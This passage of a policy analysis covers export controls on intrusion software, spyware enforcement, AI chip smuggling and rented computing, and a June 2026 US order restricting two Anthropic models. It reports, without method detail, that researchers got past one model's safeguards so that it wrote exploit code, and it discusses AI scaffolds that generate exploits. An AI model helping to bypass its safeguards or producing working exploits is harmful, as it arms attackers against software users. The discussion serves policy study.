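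### What the later changes let through

Wassenaar published the results in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes:

- "Command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with". A sandbox that only observes malware probably falls outside the new wording, while a spyware console remains inside it.
- A new note exempted technical information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A researcher can now privately explain a flaw to the foreign company that has to repair it.
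- Another note exempted software that only installs updates with the owner's permission.

The members kept the word "generation", so the control could still cover tools that write exploits automatically. The United States dealt with most of the remaining difficulty through a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in October 2021 and which took effect in March 2022. The table shows how the exception applies to a controlled hacking tool, based on BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

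| Recipient | Licence |
|---|---|
| Company in Germany | Not needed |
| Bank, insurer, hospital or American subsidiary in China | Not needed |
| Other private company in China | Needed, unless it is fixing a flaw or responding to an attack |
| Chinese government, or anyone acting for it | Needed |
| Anyone in Iran | Needed |

The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. A sale to a German company therefore needs a licence if the seller has reason to think the company will use the tool to attack a competitor's computers.

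BIS expected only 170 additional licence applications a year. In 2015, Google alone had expected to file more than ten times as many. The 2021 rule received 12 comments. One commenter said the estimated paperwork cost of $2,520 a year was far too low but gave no other figure.

Some of the burden on defenders remained. One company complained that it would have to check whether a bug hunter worked for a foreign government before discussing a flaw. In the final rule in the Federal Register (2022), BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement so that those governments could not obtain tools through intermediaries. BIS also added the ACE test of intent to the older licence exception for encryption. Penetration-testing software that includes encryption usually falls under the encryption entry, so an exporter could otherwise have avoided the test by adding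 encryption to a tool.

The rule leaves two large gaps. It does not cover the exploits themselves, though military ones may count as munitions. And a person who runs a hacking tool on an American server for a foreign client has not exported it, because the regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services.

### Enforcement against spyware makers

European Union countries began licensing intrusion tools around the start of 2015, years before the United States. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold police and intelligence agencies a system for taking over phones and computers. Italy gave it a global licence, which let it sell to dozens of countries without approval for each customer. In July 2015 a hacker published the company's internal files, which showed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy revoked the global licence in the spring of 2016 and required approval for each sale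 outside the EU. A new owner relaunched the business in 2019 as Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed the spyware was the company's.

Germany went further and brought criminal charges. Researchers found spyware made by FinFisher, a Munich company, on a fake website aimed at the Turkish opposition in 2017. Campaign groups filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises in 2020. FinFisher became insolvent and closed in 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

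The definition seems to have caused little trouble in these cases, since both companies openly sold hacking systems to governments. Identifying their customers was harder, and the authorities got much of that information from a hacker and from outside researchers.

Companies could also look for a more lenient government. Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, shifted its business from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating its founder in 2019. The Greek government later acknowledged licensing exports of Predator to Madagascar. Both countries apply the EU's control list, but each decides which exports to license.

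NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, had export licences from Israel's defence ministry. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American products, software or technology. American officials said foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and government officials. The listing added to NSO's financial problems, and a possible sale to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed in 2022. But the company survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025.

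Enforcement has therefore closed one well-known supplier and weakened others without ending the trade. The British government estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial hacking software over the previous decade. Nobody has established how many would have bought it without the controls. American policy has become less consistent. The Treasury sanctioned people linked to Intellexa in 2024, then lifted the sanctions on three of them in December 2025.

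### Software for analysing images from above

In January 2020 BIS used a functional definition to control a type of AI software. The entry covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that recognises patterns in images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. The program also had to do all of the following:

- let the user mark objects such as vehicles or houses through a graphical interface
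- standardise the examples by scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find similar objects by matching their rotation.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, criticised this wording in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. He argued that only the last of these features was unusual in machine learning. The same code could analyse medical scans or game images without falling under the control, and similar software was already public. He concluded that the more widely useful a technology is, the less a government achieves by controlling one use of it. He preferred numerical limits, such as limits on the size of the features on a chip. But MTOPS limits were also numerical, and buyers got around them by connecting ordinary computers.

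A developer could also easily avoid the wording by leaving out the graphical interface. Wassenaar's 2013 entry for internet surveillance systems had likewise required a product to perform every function on a list, and it attracted far fewer objections in 2015 than the entry for hacking tools. A long list of required functions spares most innocent products, but it also lets a determined exporter escape the control by removing one of those functions.

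The geospatial control was temporary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), it could last up to three years while the United States asked Wassenaar to adopt it. If Wassenaar did not, the software would move to EAR99, a catch-all class of items that seldom need a licence. BIS extended the control twice, the second time until 5 January 2023, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Wassenaar's members do not appear to have adopted the control, so it probably lapsed.

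### An AI scaffold that finds flaws

Suppose an American company builds a scaffold like Google's Big Sleep to look for flaws in software, and keeps the code private. If the scaffold only finds flaws and writes inputs that crash a program, it is probably not a controlled tool. A simple crash does not defeat the computer's protections or make it follow outside instructions, so the input that causes it is not intrusion software.

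Suppose the company adds a stage in which the model writes an exploit that gets past those protections, and the scaffold tests it and tries again until it works. The output is intrusion software, and the company has modified the scaffold to generate it, so the control probably applies. Yet a defender may want this stage because, as Bratus argued in 2015, a working exploit proves that a flaw needs urgent repair.

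Under ACE, the company could sell the scaffold to a German software maker without a licence, unless it had reason to expect that the scaffold would be used in an unauthorised attack. It would need a licence to sell the scaffold to a Chinese ministry. The company could also publish the code, and the published code would fall outside the regulations. Or it could keep the scaffold on an American server and run it for foreign clients without exporting anything.

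A functional definition matches the danger more closely than a compute threshold here, because it can distinguish the two versions of the scaffold even though neither adds training compute. But it cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender who uses the same version. The ACE exception separates them based on who the customer is and what the seller knows about the customer's plans. A seller can assess both much more easily for a few corporate customers than for thousands of anonymous accounts.

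The definition also works best for specialised tools. A general scaffold such as mini-swe-agent can run commands and test code, and a capable model can supply the knowledge of how to attack. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working exploits, although its developer sells it for general use. Neither a general scaffold nor a general model is likely to count as "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, even if the two generate it together. American officials restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through an order addressed to the company. Extending the definition to any software capable of writing exploits would cover such models, but also the ordinary coding assistants that defenders use to repair their own programs.

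## Enforcing controls on AI chips and rented computing

A model that can write exploits needs chips whether an attacker or a defender is using it. Governments can control chips better than software because few companies make the advanced ones and large clusters are hard to hide. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling to China by citing the weight of the hardware, almost two tonnes for one of Nvidia's newest systems. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

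People smuggle chips despite their bulk, but auditors can look for the customs entries, invoices and servers involved. Researchers can use this evidence to estimate how many chips have been smuggled, while nobody can make a comparable estimate for copies of a file.

### The American rules since 2022

BIS has changed the chip controls repeatedly since it introduced them on 7 October 2022.

| Date | Main change |
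|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China chips above set limits on speed and on how fast they exchange data |
| October 2023 | A new measure of processing power replaces the limit on data exchange |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide and sets country quotas, but the government never enforces it |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider some chip sales to China case by case |
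| November 2026 | The controls extend to chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, and to five more countries |

In 2023, BIS adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also measured its January 2025 quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Its guidance said that chips licensed for an ordinary buyer would count against the quota of the country where the buyer installed them. A data-centre company that had passed a government review could get a separate quota. Unlike checks on buyers, quotas limit how much a middleman can divert even if officials never identify the final user. But they also restrict honest buyers, and industry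 and allied governments protested.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had previously refused licences for these sales by default. The rule lets a manufacturer ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent prohibited users from using the chips remotely.

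The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term. But the sales do not seem to have weakened China's effort to replace American chips with its own, which was supposed to be the long-term benefit. They have also been small so far. Only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

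### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The October 2022 limits covered only chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were as fast as its A100 and H100 for most AI calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits in October 2023, and both chips then needed a licence.

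Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of an H100's processing speed, well under the new limit. But it had more memory than an H100 and could read it faster. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP. The United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer.

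Buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining ordinary computers. With AI chips, the manufacturer itself got around the limits by reducing whichever quantity the rule measured and keeping the others high. This was legal, and it let BIS see what it was permitting. But BIS took a year to correct the October 2022 limits, and DeepSeek's cluster shows how much a developer could do with the chips those limits allowed.

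### Smuggling through third countries

The most closely examined case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with strong ties to China. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the United States put the company and six affiliates on its Entity List in November 2026.

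In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Grunewald points out that these servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business could explain.

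CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

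Trade records give a partial check on the median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy some 90,000 chips, which would be a large quantity for a single route but only about a seventh of the median estimate.

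### Where the figure of 1.5 gigawatts comes from

On 12 November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) published a larger estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. It comes from the Accelerator Model, a commercial database that tracks AI chips from production to destination. The database belongs to SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip industry. The article does not show the calculation. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) and other news summaries repeated the estimate in December.

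On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explained the reasoning in *No Red Flags*. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving the countries that make them with the number in known data centres outside China, and consistently finds that more have left than have arrived. It also draws on private sources. As public evidence, *No Red Flags* cites trade statistics in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

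Nanos and colleagues give an innocent explanation for much of that mismatch. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so they looked at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is about what an AI server costs and far more than an ordinary one.

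The prices are good evidence that AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia, but they cannot confirm the figure of 1.5 gigawatts. That figure depends on the private database, and this kind of comparison could also count chips sitting in warehouses or in data centres that SemiAnalysis has missed.

Converting gigawatts into chips adds uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the total at up to 1.5 million, or one kilowatt per chip. But a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run fewer than 1.2 million H100s, even before counting power for cooling. Newer chips each draw more power and do more work per kilowatt. Either way, the estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, partly because it includes most of 2026.

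### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting access to them in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company had its headquarters in China. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it took the same view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The supplier was selling a service, which the regulations do not cover. A supplier that needed a licence to ship a server to Shanghai could therefore install it in Malaysia and rent it to the same customer.

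*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent. That is more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of China's total computing power, although Chinese companies rent only part of this supply. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power China uses for AI.

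Patel and colleagues argue that the United States gains from such rentals because American companies earn money from them, officials can monitor what Chinese developers are doing, and the government could cut off access almost instantly. The government can neither monitor nor cut off a chip that has been smuggled into China. This argument is good for companies that run their services on rented chips, since a cut-off would stop those services. It is weaker for training, because a customer can download the finished model's weights and still run them elsewhere after a cut-off.

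Congress has tried to deal with the gap by changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. The House had passed it but the Senate had not yet done so when BIS acted, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### The rule of 19 November 2026

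The new rule controls the supply of chips instead of the rental of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if the supplier knows that it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials review applications case by case.

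A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster adds that putting American chips in foreign-made equipment does not avoid the requirement.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several that are linked and work as a unit. That is the processing power of about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. They could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro or, in under a minute, repeat the fine-tuning described in *s1*. The limit therefore mainly affects frontier training and large services.

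A company might stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model this way, but they would matter much less for answering users' questions, because each site could run its own copies of the model.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. The rule also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a foreign designer's chip does not need a licence. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to order chips through designers in third countries.

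The rules have two main exclusions. The data-centre requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for the five countries, provided that suppliers report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This exclusion does not cover rentals, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a new licence but still needs a licence to use them for large Chinese customers.

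The rule took effect at once, with some time to adjust:

- Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way.
- The public can comment until 19 January 2027.
- Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face "future export restrictions".

The last of these deadlines shows how much the rule depends on chip sales. An operator that ignores it may lose access to new chips, but it still has its old ones. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about existing data centres contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority. It could also cover data centres in the United States, which Chinese companies can legally build and use from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

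Companies reacted before the government had enforced anything. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. So a few large suppliers can make a control effective very quickly, though some of the business they stopped may have been lawful.

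### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries and the government's ability to enforce the rule. The choice is easy to defend for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where investigators have found suspicious orders or where trade records do not match. Indonesia's average server prices also look suspicious, but none of the cases above involves Brazil. Whichever countries are listed, a smuggler can set up the next company in a sixth, and BIS could add that country only after noticing. Nanos and colleagues even believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-exports from the United States.

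Officials will also need more information than they did for the MTOPS limits, when they fell behind even on confirming that computers were in the right buildings. Under the new rule, they have to find out who is renting a cluster, who owns that customer and sometimes what the chips are computing. The same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, so the effectiveness of the exclusion for recommender systems depends on how well officials inspect what the chips are used for.

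The Bureau of Industry and Security did not write the rule it has to enforce. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before.

Staff shortages do not explain every delay. According to the government, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The United States did not restrict exports to the company until November 2026. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and that President Trump suggested Commerce might have waited to avoid damaging relations with China.

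### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. A server at a known location could send each chip a signal, which the chip would answer using a secret key stored only on that chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. An answer from a chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

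Such a check could have shown quickly whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were still in Southeast Asia. But somebody has to run the servers and protect the keys, and owners who keep their clusters off the internet for security would have to connect them. Foreign customers may also suspect that chips that report their location contain a hidden off switch, which would give them another reason to buy Chinese chips. A chip that has stopped responding may be in China or just unplugged, so an inspector still has to visit.

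Location checks cannot reveal who is renting a chip. For that, cloud companies would have to identify their customers, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs such a scheme, or something similar, to enforce its existing policies and learn how companies evade them. Under the November rule, data centres already have to investigate a customer's direct and indirect owners.

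Honest customers and small cloud companies would do much of the paperwork for customer checks, while a determined buyer can try to evade the checks by registering a company in a neutral country. Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean, and reporters who visited its office there in 2025 found two employees. Customer checks work better against a tenant who needs thousands of chips for months, because a company with so few employees stands out when it rents a large cluster. The checks would hardly ever catch someone who rents a few chips for a day.

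The two measures also depend on each other. If cloud companies turn away Chinese customers but nobody tracks the chips, those customers can pay more for smuggled ones. Tracking alone would leave renting as the easy alternative.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The controls could still slow Chinese AI development, even though the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. Its developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in *The Business Times*.

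These two facts are compatible because Chinese developers reached that position with the help of restricted chips. Besides renting chips abroad, some may use smuggled ones at home. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, a company that distributes drones rents banned Nvidia servers in China to Moonshot, after buying them from a firm that belongs to an online seller of liquor. Moonshot disputes the documents. A short lag achieved with leaked chips is evidence of poor enforcement, and it does not show how well Chinese developers would do without the leaks.

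Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that a shortage of chips probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers have published, and that stricter controls have coincided with faster development of Chinese chips. DeepSeek's work with the H800's slower connections is consistent with this argument. But the timing does not prove that the controls caused either one. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save money, and China had its own reasons to build a chip industry.

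Even if scarcity did produce better methods, American companies can use the published ones on larger clusters. Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests they need more chips. In Leong's interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (2026), Yang, of the technology news site The Information, describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as having more money than computing power to spend it on.

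Chinese chips can make up part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged in 2025 that domestic supply was insufficient for frontier training, because many developers shared it and many of the chips were defective. Huawei's Horinger site has weakened that judgment. At its August 2026 size, it could in principle repeat the training of Grok-3 in about four and a half months. That helps Huawei more than Moonshot, which has to get its computing power from others.

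Moonshot's forecast is probably the best available indication of the effect of full enforcement, but it is a company's guess, reported second-hand, about losing all overseas access. The November rule allows licences and smaller rentals and does not cover data centres in the United States, so the actual delay should be shorter. The delay Moonshot expects would still be substantial. If Moonshot released a major model every year instead of every six months, and nobody else released a better one in between, the best open-weight model would fall about six months further behind before each new release.

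## The June 2026 order restricting access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could receive Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and it treated using the models over the internet as receiving them. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The order restricted online access directly, but when BIS, an agency within the department, dealt with rented computing that November, it regulated the supply of chips and not the renting itself.

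### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. It also approved the release, according to an unnamed person close to the company quoted in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

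Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in a Bloomberg report that News Times reposted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees counted as foreign persons, even those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

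The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed the next day that the department had sent it. Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. By then Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but was complying, and that its other models would stay online.

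Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

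Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which several news outlets saw. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

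The end of the order is the best-documented part because Lutnick announced it publicly. In a 30 June post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 became available again the next day.

A third letter set out the terms. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises it. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". That wording appears in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer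 against the government.

### The reasons for the order

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter included no evidence of this risk, and a department spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Most of what is known about what prompted the order comes from Anthropic and the press. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the research.

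David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

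The House members asked when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. The answers would help settle which account is right, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

Press reports also suggested a different explanation for the order. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed the order to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Such a concern would fit Lutnick's stated reason better than the Amazon research does, but it would not explain why the order covered Fable 5, and Anthropic does not mention it in either of its statements.

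### Whether online access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. These letters are fairly common in the chip trade. They usually name particular foreign customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but this one covered every foreign person.

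The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The House members pointed out that the Act requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying such technologies, and asked whether Commerce had met those requirements.

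The other ground was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. Mayer Brown says that basing a worldwide requirement on that rule is unprecedented. The government could reply that a narrower order would not have worked, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a third country. But that argument applies to almost any online service, so accepting it would leave the rule with no geographical limit.

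Even if the models were controlled items, Anthropic needed a licence only for an export, a transfer or a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions:

- In January 2009, in the opinion that left rented computing uncontrolled, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that a supplier did not have to ask about customers' nationality, because it was shipping them no software or technology. It did need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain weapons programmes.
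- In 2011 BIS advised that the foreign administrators of a cloud system did not need a deemed-export licence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).
- In November 2014 it considered programs that customers use on a server without downloading them. "There is no export of software", it concluded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), even when the customer is a foreign government.

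DeButts (2014) wrote that the last of these completed the explanation of how online software providers could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. But the opinions are weaker than a regulation. Each answered one company's question, and the 2009 letter warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. The 2014 opinion also says "there may be export of technology" when a server sends processed data back to a user.

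That remark leaves room for an argument that Rozenshtein considers plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. But this would justify controlling only certain answers, and Lutnick restricted both models entirely. Most of Fable 5's replies in its first three days presumably had nothing to do with controlled items.

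The government might also argue that access amounts to a release because a foreign company can distil the model by training its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reverse-engineer it. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The comparison with object code applies only to foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad does count as an export. For users abroad, the stronger objection is that Anthropic never sent them a copy of the model.

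Congress seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the act, which would give BIS that power, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

It was also unclear whether the order covered online use. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Its main sentence requires a licence for exporting the models and does not mention online use. In his second letter, Lutnick made the department's intent somewhat clearer by referring to letting trusted partners "access" Mythos 5. Anthropic had little reason to try the narrower reading on 12 June, when it had 90 minutes to act and faced a threat of prosecution.

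Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform" in its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion claimed the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow.

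Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The dispute, like the investigation into PGP, ended before any court decided what counts as an export.

### Switching off a hosted model

The order was very effective at cutting off access, since a single letter to Anthropic stopped the use of two models worldwide within hours. Anthropic could do this because it had kept the weights and every customer depended on its servers. Nobody could have cut off access this way to PGP, or to a scaffold that people have already downloaded.

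Anthropic could not cut off foreigners while still serving Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a model in the cloud may be harder to regulate than software. That seems right for selective control, although shutting off access completely is far easier.

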